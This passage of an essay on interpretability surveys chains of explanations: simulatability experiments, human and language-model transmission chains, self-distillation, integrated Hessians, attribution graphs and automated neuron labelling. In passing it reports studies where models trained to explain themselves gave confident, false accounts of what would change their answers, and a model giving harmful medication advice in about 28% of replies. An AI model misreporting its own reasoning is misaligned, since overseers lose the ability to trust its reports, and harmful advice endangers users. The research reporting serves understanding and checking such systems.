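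Pruthi and colleagues also gave 30 people a similar test. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that the people's results differed significantly from the models' results. An explanation that teaches a model well may therefore not help Alice much.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, trained explanations to maximize how much a student model learned. With 500 reviews, the student's agreement with the target rose from 81.7% to 91.5%. Some standard explanations lowered agreement, one of them from 83.4% to 81.8% with 1,000 reviews. The student that reached 91.5% still disagreed with the target on 8.5% of new cases. If ten successive links had that error rate and their errors were independent, the last function would disagree with the target on about 42% of cases.

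More recent experiments use large language models, which can explain their own answers in words. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of them yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Given the first model's answer, a second model predicted how the first would answer for a patient who differed in at most two respects, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model was explaining itself. They removed 11% to 37% of the errors that predictors made without them. A model's own explanation also improved predictions more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger.

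But on 5% to 15% of the questions, all five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a worse result for odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Across five predictors, the models' ordinary explanations did not improve accuracy. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the trained models gave confident, specific and often false accounts of what would have changed their answers. The first experiment used short records with a fixed list of features, which leave less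 room for error.

The choice of student matters too. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict the target without using the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares models trained on an explanation with models that only read it. Lists of important features that helped the models that read them did not reliably help the models trained on them.

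### People learning from people

In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky tested the predicted drift towards a shared prior. Each of their 288 participants saw horizontal bars on a screen and set the height of a vertical bar for each one, following a rule they had to discover. Each person practised on 50 bars, seeing the right answer each time, and then answered 50 more without feedback. The next person practised on those 50 answers as if they were correct.

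Each chain was nine people long. The first person learned one of four rules: height rose in a straight line as width increased, fell in a straight line, followed a U-shaped curve, or was random. Eight chains started from each rule. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with the rising line. These included all eight that had started with it, so 20 of the other 24 replaced their original rule with it. Three chains settled on the falling line and one never settled. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that the change usually happened within the first four learners.

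Someone who saw only the ninth person's answers could therefore rarely tell which rule the chain started with. Chains that started with the rising line kept it throughout, but only because people already expected it.

As in the regress, each person had access only to the previous person's function, but the participants learned from answers, without any explanations. They did not choose which answers to ask for, and they did not know that their own answers would teach somebody else. A person who noticed the falling line could have described it as "the wider, the shorter", which the next person would probably have understood at once. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how quickly people would lose a simple rule that they were free to describe. We can learn less from it about complicated rules, which nobody can put in a sentence.

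### Language models passing on text

Experimenters can run far longer chains with language models. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues told a model to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction. They ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, using six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, with five repetitions of each combination.

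They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. To find out where each property was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts its value after 50 steps from its value at the start:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0.$$

If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, repeatedly applying the line moves every text toward the same value, $I/(1-s)$, which the paper calls an attractor. The closer $s$ is to zero, the faster texts approach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $I$ is 200 characters and $s$ is 0.5. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after 50 steps and 550 after 100, while a text of 100 characters grows to 250 and then 325. Both lengths approach 400.

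Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing, while length rose with some models and fell with others. Attractors were weakest when models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they continued it. Results after one step were a poor guide to results after many. For example, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after a single step, but within nine steps the order had reversed. Similarly, the explanation method that does best in a single-link test could do worse than other methods in a chain.

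A text can keep its length and tone while its content changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. A stronger model then checked each claim in the result against the original. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the story was that a small car had received compensation because a large rock hit it, and that there had been an explosion.

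Facts disappeared slowly when the text was translated between English and French, and much faster when the other language was Thai. In the hardest version, each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English. The original supported only about 5% of the claims after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred, so nearly all the damage happened within the first ten rounds, or 50 translations.

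A stricter prompt slowed the drift, and so did a lower temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. With the temperature close to zero and French as the other language, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, much as a chain of explanations would on reaching a fixed point.

Unlike a translator, who tries to keep everything, Bob leaves things out on purpose. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave models a job closer to Bob's, telling each one to share the important parts of a text with the next. They passed a 195-word news article about library repairs along 100 separate chains of 100 steps. Of the article's 26 trackable facts and qualifications, 8.8 survived on average. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number stayed at about nine.

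Some of this is not error, since a model that drops a minor detail has followed the instruction. The kind of detail dropped matters more, because percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt soon disappeared, while names, places and the cost of the repairs tended to survive. The figure Bob gives Alice for how often his model is wrong about the bank's model is the kind of detail that such a chain would lose first.

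At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to present the information to a human reader. The average number of surviving details rose only from 8.7 to 8.8, as the data processing inequality would suggest, because the model had only the last message to work from. In tests across several kinds of text, people who read the final versions remembered the facts less well than people who read the originals, but found the text more credible and polished.

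### What if every learner can examine the original?

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), later learners could go back to the starting point, unlike those in the chains above. People played unfamiliar video games and left written advice for the next player, who could edit it before passing it on. Liu (2026) reports in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* that chains of eight people with two lives each improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

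Of the human chains, this one is the closest to a chain of explanations, because people passed on accounts of how something works. But each player could also test the advice against the game itself, like a Bob2 who can run the bank's model as well as question Alice. The main measure was how well people played, and a player can do well with partly wrong advice.

Liu adapted this design for language models and added a way to check what the messages said. The models played 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one, the player has to set two dials by reading lamps, and the game ends if the player takes too long to finish an operation. A 300-character statement of the rules is enough for a model to win nearly every time. In the chain, each of eight agents played one life and wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent played all eight lives and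 remembered everything.

All six models learned less in the chain than a single agent did. The chains kept improving, but after eight lives they reached the level that a single agent reached after two and a half to four. To find out why, Liu changed one thing at a time. The table gives the average scores, out of 5, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its chain lost most.

| What the next player receives | Average score in lives 5–8 |
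|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| Nothing new, because the same agent plays on | 4.24 |

In the worst ten games, the ordinary chain is 2.59 behind the single agent. Basing each note on the last one accounts for 1.82 of this gap, and compressing the record into 300 characters accounts for 0.82. Changing the player adds nothing to it (−0.05). Over all 56 games, the ordinary chain is only 0.64 behind, and basing notes on the full record recovers 0.39 of that.

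In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, 89% of the facts that were correct in one note were still correct in the next. If every fact had that same chance at each step, about 44% of the correct facts in the first note would stay correct in every note through the eighth. Players added a missing fact in the next note only 14% of the time, and they kept false statements more often than they corrected them. Allowing longer notes helped, but asking for evidence or a list of open questions made little difference.

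The first player in telephone knows the whole message, but no agent in this chain did. Many of the rules take several lives to work out, so each agent saw only part of the evidence and left out observations it couldn't yet interpret. The chain mostly failed to gather knowledge, rather than losing what it already had. A chain of explanations would have the same trouble if each Bob could test the target model only a few times. The remedy would also be the same, because a Bob with all the earlier test results could fit his explanation to them instead of to the last person's summary.

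### Models trained on their predecessors' outputs

In repeated distillation, every learner is a trained function, as in the formal regress, and researchers can measure how far the last differs from the first. Mobahi and colleagues found in experiments that performance on the task improved in early rounds and then declined, as their theory predicts.

A student that improves on the original can't be a perfect copy of it. Suppose that $f$ gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and its student gets 92. They must disagree on at least 2 cases, and could disagree on as many as 18 if the student corrects all 10 of $f$'s mistakes and makes 8 new ones. A bank that wants to predict who will repay should prefer the student, but an applicant whom $f$ refused should not rely on the student to explain the refusal, because it might have approved the loan.

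Engineers now often use a language model as its own teacher, and they must decide how close the teacher should stay to an earlier version. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) compares three choices. When the teacher was always the student's latest version, small random changes fed back into the training until it broke down. A teacher frozen at the start kept the training stable, but the student did less well because the teacher never improved. A running average of the student's recent versions worked best.

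*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) reports similar drift. Its method controls the drift by penalising the model for moving too far from a recent saved copy, which is replaced at regular intervals.

Both methods let the reference point move because they are meant to improve the model's performance on its task. For a chain of explanations, a frozen teacher would be the right choice, because people want to understand the original model, including its mistakes.

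A student can also pick up habits that have little to do with accuracy. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) presents a theory in which a teacher's general tendency to refuse requests carries over to its student, which may then teach another.

### How good is the telephone comparison?

None of these experiments tests Watson and Floridi's game along a full chain, with an explanation at every link and a final comparison between the last function and the first. The single-link tests use explanations but have no chain, and most of the chain experiments pass on answers or stories rather than explanations. Together, the results still give reason to expect that later functions will differ from the original, as Watson and Floridi say, but they also suggest some corrections to that account.

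Most of the changes had a direction, unlike accidental mishearings in a game of telephone. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) makes this point about a simulation in which 300 generations of small neural networks learned the meanings of invented words like "most" and "some". Errors built up over the generations, but they reflected what was easy for the networks to learn, and the chain magnified that bias. The learners don't have to follow Bayes's theorem for this to happen. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites evidence of the same effect in learners that adjust their parameters step by step, as neural networks do. Asking several people at the end of different chains would therefore be a poor check, because they may all have drifted to the same wrong answer.

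Watson and Floridi also refer to long chains, but the people in Kalish's experiment usually replaced the original rule within four links, and the news article lost most of its details within 20. The chains people are likely to meet are short. For example, a patient whose doctor has read an explanation of a diagnostic model is two links from the model.

Finally, players of telephone may lose the message partly because they have no use for it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes experiments on invented languages that people or models learned from one another. The languages degenerated when learners only had to reproduce them. When learners also had to communicate, the languages stayed easy to learn but could still express the necessary distinctions. Alice has a use for her explanation, and if her rule about income is wrong, she may discover the mistake from the bank's next decision.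 Alice2 has no such check, because she asked only about Alice's predictions.

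## Where are explanations already treated as models to be explained?

Psychologists and engineers mostly build chains of learners to study what happens in them. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models produce their outputs, also build chains of explanations for practical use. When an explanation is too large to read or leaves an obvious question unanswered, they apply a second method to it, and sometimes a third to the result.

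### Explaining one attribution with another

An attribution method divides a model's output among the features of the input, as SHAP does. One such method, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for having no information, such as a blank picture or a list of zeros. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and measures at each point how fast the output changes with feature $i$. It then averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

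$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

Suppose the function is $f = x_1x_2$, the point is (2, 3) and the baseline is zero. The slope for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises from 0 to 3 along the straight line from the baseline to the point and averages 1.5. Since $x_1$ changes by 2, its attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 1, and $x_2$ changes by 3, so its attribution is also 3. The two attributions add up to the output, 6.

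These numbers don't show that the function multiplies its inputs. The function $1.5x_1 + x_2$ has the same output and attributions at (2, 3), although its two features don't interact.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, noticed that $\phi_i$ returns a number for every input, so it is a function too. They therefore applied integrated gradients to it:

$$\Gamma_{i,j}(x) = \phi_j\bigl(\phi_i(x)\bigr).$$

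Integrated Hessians attributes part of feature $i$'s importance to feature $j$. The procedure is named after the Hessian, a table of a function's second derivatives.

For the product, $\phi_1$ is $x_1x_2/2$, half of $f$, so its attributions are half as large, at 1.5 for each feature. $\phi_2$ is the same function, so the second round gives four values of 1.5, which again add up to 6. For the sum, $\phi_1$ is $1.5x_1$, so the second feature's attribution is zero.

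| Function | First round | Second round ($\Gamma_{1,1}$, $\Gamma_{1,2}$, $\Gamma_{2,1}$, $\Gamma_{2,2}$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| $1.5x_1 + x_2$ | 3, 3 | 3, 0, 0, 3 |

The second round therefore separates two functions that the first could not. It also helps with real models. Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". One was 98.2% confident that it was positive, and the other was 97.6% confident that it was negative. In the first classifier, "not" and "bad" together pushed the output toward positive, although "bad" alone pushed it toward negative. The second had mostly learned that pairs such as "movie" and "bad" are negative.

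A third round is possible because $\Gamma_{i,j}$ is also a function. Janizek and colleagues mention that one could apply the method any number of times, though they don't pursue it. For $x_1x_2$, the third round gives eight values of 0.75, and the tenth gives 1,024 values of about 0.006. The values still add up to 6, but nobody learns anything new after the second round, because each new function is a smaller copy of the last.

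A third round can help if three features act together. At the point (1, 1, 1), the product $x_1x_2x_3$ has the same first-round and second-round values as

$$\tfrac{4}{9}(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) - \tfrac{1}{9}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3),$$

which never multiplies all three. Only the third round tells them apart. In general, if a function is a sum of products of at most $n$ different features, the values from round $n$ determine those from every later round. The regress can continue for ever, but for such functions the understanding it provides runs out at a known point.

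With a neural network, people usually have to stop sooner. Janizek and colleagues studied a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, using 1,235 input features. A second round of explanation over all the features gives about 1.5 million values for each patient, and a third would give 1.9 billion. In the first round, they found that the drug Venetoclax mattered most, but how much it mattered varied from case to case. In the second, they traced some of this variation to whether the other drug was Artemisinin. To find out why that interaction also varied, they plotted it against the activity of a group of cancer genes instead of running a third round, and found that it tended to be stronger in patients with higher activity.

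This chain involves two approximations. First, a computer replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Janizek and colleagues check the result by seeing whether the values add up to the right total, and fewer than 300 points were generally enough. Second, they have to alter many of the networks they explain. A common component called a ReLU makes a network's output piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero and the second round would find no interactions. They replace the ReLU with a smooth curve, which changes the outputs very little, but the values then strictly describe the smoothed network rather than the original.

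The check on the total can detect a bad calculation but not a useless explanation, since the 1,024 tiny values also pass it. Repetition doesn't cause drift here because every round calculates its values from $f$. Drift could start only when somebody reads the values and forms a rule from them.

### A stand-in for a language model

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic explain language models through a longer chain, in which a second model replaces the first. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its layers contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. An MLP's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

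Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a model called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. It has millions of units called features, but only a few are active at a time, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\ell}\bigl\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda S.$$

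Here $y^\ell$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the transcoder's imitation of it, $S$ grows with the number and strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $S$. Like LIME, this formula combines a measure of error with a penalty for complexity, but the transcoder imitates steps inside the model across a wide range of texts.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a small language model with 18 layers, the best replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The transcoder reproduced the MLP outputs with an average error of only about 11.5%, but each layer of the replacement works on the output of the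 imperfect layers before it, so errors can build up.

A stand-in that gives a different answer from the original model half the time would be a poor basis for an explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between its output and the stand-in's at each layer and token, and add that difference back as an error term. If an MLP's output is 10 and the features supply 7, the error term is 3. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from the others, at their values in the original model.

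The corrected version, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only for the prompt from which the error terms came, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The exact match is also no evidence that the features are right, because a replacement with no features at all would match just as well, with the error terms supplying everything.

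The explanation is a diagram of the local replacement model called an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. An arrow from one node to another carries the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the first node and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The weights of the arrows that reach a feature add up to its input. When the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, the model continued with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, which led from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter.

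### How much of the model is in the graph?

Error terms have no arrows leading into them, so nobody can trace an explanation back past one. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than error terms, weighted by how much each node affects the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the output.

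Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error term. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs had similar scores of 0.80 and 0.61. When they built the graph for the same prompt from an older kind of transcoder, whose features each contribute to only one layer, completeness was 0.78 but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

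In one case, the model refused a prompt that asked, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for software to search for passwords. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that influence the output least and counts what it removes as error. The table shows the effect for one prompt.

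| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (usual setting) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, people group similar features and name each group. Three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts become one box, because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues don't score this step, but invite readers to judge the groups. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, since the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull. The diagrams most readers see therefore come from a step whose losses are unmeasured.

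Errors in feature labels can be serious. When researchers studied how a model adds two-digit numbers, they could run all 10,000 possible sums and see exactly when each feature was active. This showed that several labels they had based on ordinary text were wrong. They had labeled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, but it responds only when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common in subjects where nobody can list every case.

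### Checking the end of the chain against the beginning

Someone who reads the finished diagram is several steps away from the language model, but can still test the diagram on the model directly. If the diagram is right, suppressing a group of features should have the effect the arrows predict. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with 36 + 59, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, but the model answered 91.

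They also made the comparison for many pairs of features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. One layer after a change, the effects in the local replacement model were similar to those in the original model, but the differences grew over further layers. A graph may therefore correctly show which features matter but be unreliable for predicting how changing one of them affects much later layers.

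Anthropic's researchers keep the original model and can return to it after any step, whereas Alice2 can test only Alice's predictions. The intermediate steps may still be inaccurate, but checking them against the original model can reveal errors.

The tests don't find everything, though. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns, so their graphs show which information moved between tokens but not why. When a model chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The tests also hold attention at its original values, so they can't reveal what the graph left out.

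### Filling in what the first graphs left out

Researchers have since worked on this omission. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and add the result to the graph. The OpenMOSS group has built what it calls complete replacement models, which replace attention as well as MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now lets people generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

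*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead describes changing the model being explained, by training it further so that it uses less attention. After this training, accounting for 90% of the total attribution took 16.1 times fewer connections between tokens than in the original GPT-2. The graph is much smaller, but it is not a post hoc explanation of the original model, because the training produced a different one.

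The method has also spread to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes images as well as text. Human experts still derive the final diagram from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in steps. Each of its graphs explains the activity of one feature at one position, layer and step, so explaining the whole image would need many graphs and some way to combine them.

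A graph depends on the stand-in as well as the language model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside replication, again found interesting structure with cross-layer transcoders, but it also found hints that different stand-ins may break the same mechanism into different parts. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which the answer is "Denmark". The older kind of transcoder showed a path of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may hide steps that the model takes.

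### Language models that describe other models

No one could label millions of features by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave the job to a language model, and most later methods follow theirs. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the method. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another language model, the simulator, uses only the description to predict how active the neuron will be at each token of a new passage. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

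This is close to the explanation game, with the first language model as Bob and the simulator as Alice, except that the score compares Alice's predictions with the target directly. The results were poor. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8.

A low score may mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator misapplied it, or that the neuron responds to too mixed a set of things for any short description to fit. Feldhus and Kopf object that the method relies on "another opaque LLM" (large language model), so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description. They also report that the descriptions are often too broad and change with the wording of the prompt and the choice of language model.

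Researchers can also train a language model to describe activations, the lists of numbers inside another model, instead of showing it examples. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this to test whether a model can explain itself better than other models can. Their target was Llama-3.1-8B. They trained several explainers, including a copy of the target, on features with known descriptions. Each explainer received a feature's list of numbers in place of a word in its prompt and learned to produce the description. The table gives some of the results, all out of 100.

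| Explainer | Match with the existing description | Simulator score, new features | Simulator score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (larger relative) | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (unrelated model) | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Reusing the description of the most similar feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

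The last column is the hardest test, since the explainers had been trained only on single features and now had to describe everything the target represented at one token. The target did more than twice as well as the unrelated model and beat a related model nearly nine times its size. But the target's predecessor did about as well as the target on every test. When Li and colleagues repeated the first test on another target, Gemma-2-9B, the copy of the target scored 43.5 and a version trained to follow instructions scored 57.1. Explainers seem to benefit from having internals similar to the target's and some skill at explaining, rather than from being the same model.

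They also trained explainers to predict the effects of changes. In one experiment, the target model, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was completely right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 9% for Qwen3-8B without this training. A researcher can check every prediction by removing the hint.

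Li and colleagues train a copy of the target model to explain the target, which they keep fixed. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. After training, the copy is a different model from the target, so anyone who wanted to know why it gave a certain description would have to study it separately. A copy of the target can give better explanations, but it still adds another model to be explained.

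Three other models are involved besides the target and the explainer. A sparse autoencoder, similar to a transcoder, first found the features. A language model wrote the descriptions that the explainer learned from, and another, GPT-4.1-mini, judged how well the new descriptions matched them. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that received the judge's lowest score and found that the explainer was clearly at fault in only about 27% of them. In about 44%, the existing description was vague or wrong, and in 11% the judge had made a mistake. The remaining 18% concerned features that are active too rarely to provide much evidence.

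One feature, for instance, was active on phrases such as "rather than". The existing description was that it concerned technical terms in computing, while the trained explainer correctly described it as concerning contrasts. The judge counted the explainer's answer as a complete failure. Discovering the mistake required looking at the text on which the feature was active, because comparing the two descriptions could not reveal it.

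Li and colleagues propose to address this with checks rather than another explainer. They say a model's descriptions of itself are quick to obtain, but in high-stakes uses people must always check them against more rigorous methods, such as experiments on the model. Whether people can believe an opaque explainer without knowing how it works is a separate question.

Two related projects, activation oracles and predictive concept decoders, also train language models to read activations. They skip several of the steps involved in labelling single features, because one model goes straight from the target's activations to a description in words. This shortens the chain of explanations, but more of it takes place inside a model that nobody can read.

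### Retelling attributions in words

Most people would rather read a sentence than a list of attributions, so it is natural to ask a language model to write one. This adds a link to the chain of explanations, where the attributions are already correct but the language model can misreport them. For the invented flu patient, LIME's weights counted the sneeze and headache towards flu and "no fatigue" against it. A language model might write a fluent summary in which the patient's sneezing, headache and lack of fatigue all pointed to flu. That summary would name the right features but get the direction of "no fatigue" wrong.

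Errors like this are easy to count because a program or a person can check each claim in the summary about the direction, size or order of the attributions against the numbers. This gives an error rate for the retelling alone, which is seldom possible for other links.

In November 2025 Feldhus and Kopf still described the automatic description of whole circuits, meaning the connected parts of a model that carry out a task, as an open problem. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, have since built a system that does it from start to finish. It works on neurons instead of transcoder features, and a single result passes through the following steps:

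1. The system simplifies the language model around one prompt, so that it can divide the output among the neurons exactly.
2. It keeps only the neurons whose share of the output is above a threshold, which is normally 0.5% of the total.
3. It puts neurons into groups if they respond to the same words and have the same effects on the output.
4. One language model describes what activates each group, and another describes which next tokens the group promotes or suppresses.
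5. A third language model, Claude Opus 4.6, turns the two descriptions into a short label.

An earlier method, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), also grouped and labelled the parts of a graph to save human work.

Arora and colleagues measured several of these steps. For a set of questions about state capitals, they sorted the neurons into 64 groups and scored how well the groups fitted together on a scale from −1 to 1. Their method scored 0.19, so the groups overlap a good deal, but it almost never combined neurons with opposite effects. They scored the descriptions by asking a language model to predict the neurons' attributions from them. On eight groups assembled by hand, the average correlation for what activates a group was 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for an expert. For a group's effects on the output, it was 0.81 for the language model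 and 0.65 for the expert.

The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because each of its scores was the best of 20 attempts. Some of the individual scores behind the averages were also weak. The language model's description of what activates the group that makes the model say "Austin" scored only 0.44.

The final label, which people read first, has no such score, and it also seems to vary. Arora and colleagues print two lists of labels for what appear to be the same groups of neurons. Group 0 is "western state capitals" in one list and "Montana capitals" in the other, and group 14 is "Huntington state names" in one and "West North" in the other. Someone who saw only one list would not know that the labels could have come out differently.

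They do test the labels by changing the language model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas". Both results are consistent with the labels.

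The results were more mixed for a prompt in which a hurried user has five pills left over and can't remember which to take. The model gave harmful advice, such as taking all five, in about 28% of its replies. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as one might expect. But switching off another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", reduced it to zero, the opposite of what the label suggests.

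The system's design allows another step after this one. Claude Opus 4.6 is also a language model, and someone with access to its internals could trace the neurons that led it to write "medication safety deflection", group them, and have another model label the groups. That might explain how Claude came to choose a misleading label. But a researcher who wants to know what the neurons in Llama do can find out more quickly by switching them off and reading Llama's replies.

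## Must the explainer be explained before its explanation can be believed?

A doctor who receives a heatmap with a model's diagnosis usually can't test the heatmap by switching off parts of the model, but still has to decide whether to believe it. The heatmap came from a program that the doctor may understand no better than the model. If the doctor could be justified in believing the heatmap only after that program had been explained, a third program would be needed to explain it, then a fourth to explain the third, and so on.

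### How the problem moves from one algorithm to the next

Durán and Jongsma describe the first step of this regress, using an algorithm, A, that classifies skin cancers. Their argument runs as follows.

1. No person can follow the computation by which A reaches its results.
2. To make A transparent, its developers add an interpretable predictor, P, which relates features such as the size, shape and colour of a mole to A's results.
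3. The user sees only an appealing display from P, such as a heatmap or a decision tree. For all the user knows, P is as opaque as A, and may ignore relevant variables or group cases in a biased way.
4. The user is justified in believing that P shows how A works only if someone has shown that P is transparent too.
5. P has therefore moved the problem without solving it.

Durán and Jongsma stop there, since one step gives them enough reason to look for something better than transparency. If the only way to show that P is transparent is to build a predictor of P, the same argument applies to the new predictor, and the regress begins.

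If Durán and Jongsma are right, Watson and Floridi's reply to the new-model regress doesn't work here, because each explainer needs support from the next. If the thousandth explainer in the chain has no support, neither do the other 999, so an unfinished chain would give the doctor no reason to believe any of the explanations.

### Is the explainer really opaque?

An explainer like LIME consists of an explanation model and the procedure that produced it. Anyone can work out what Bob's explanation model for the bank, "approve if income is over 40", will return for any applicant, so P is not always as opaque as A. The procedure is harder to follow. A page is enough to describe how LIME works, but a single run uses thousands of altered copies of the case, and nobody could check them all by hand.

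However, being able to read the rule doesn't tell Alice whether it is right about the bank, since Bob could have made it up. But she could have good reason to accept the rule even if he kept his procedure secret. Suppose an independent tester compares the rule with the bank's model on 300 randomly chosen applications and finds no disagreement. Alice can then be 95% confident that the rule is wrong about fewer than 1% of such applications, because a rule with a higher error rate would pass less than 5% of the time. She needs evidence that P matches A, and knowing how P works is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

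Durán and Jongsma could answer that P is supposed to represent the inner workings of A, not just match its outputs. A rule based on rent might agree with a model based on salary for nearly all real applicants, because people who earn more tend to pay more rent. This is a fair objection to testing P only on ordinary applications. But the tester could also submit invented applications with high salaries and low rents, and see whether the bank's model uses salary or rent. This test still requires no explanation of P.

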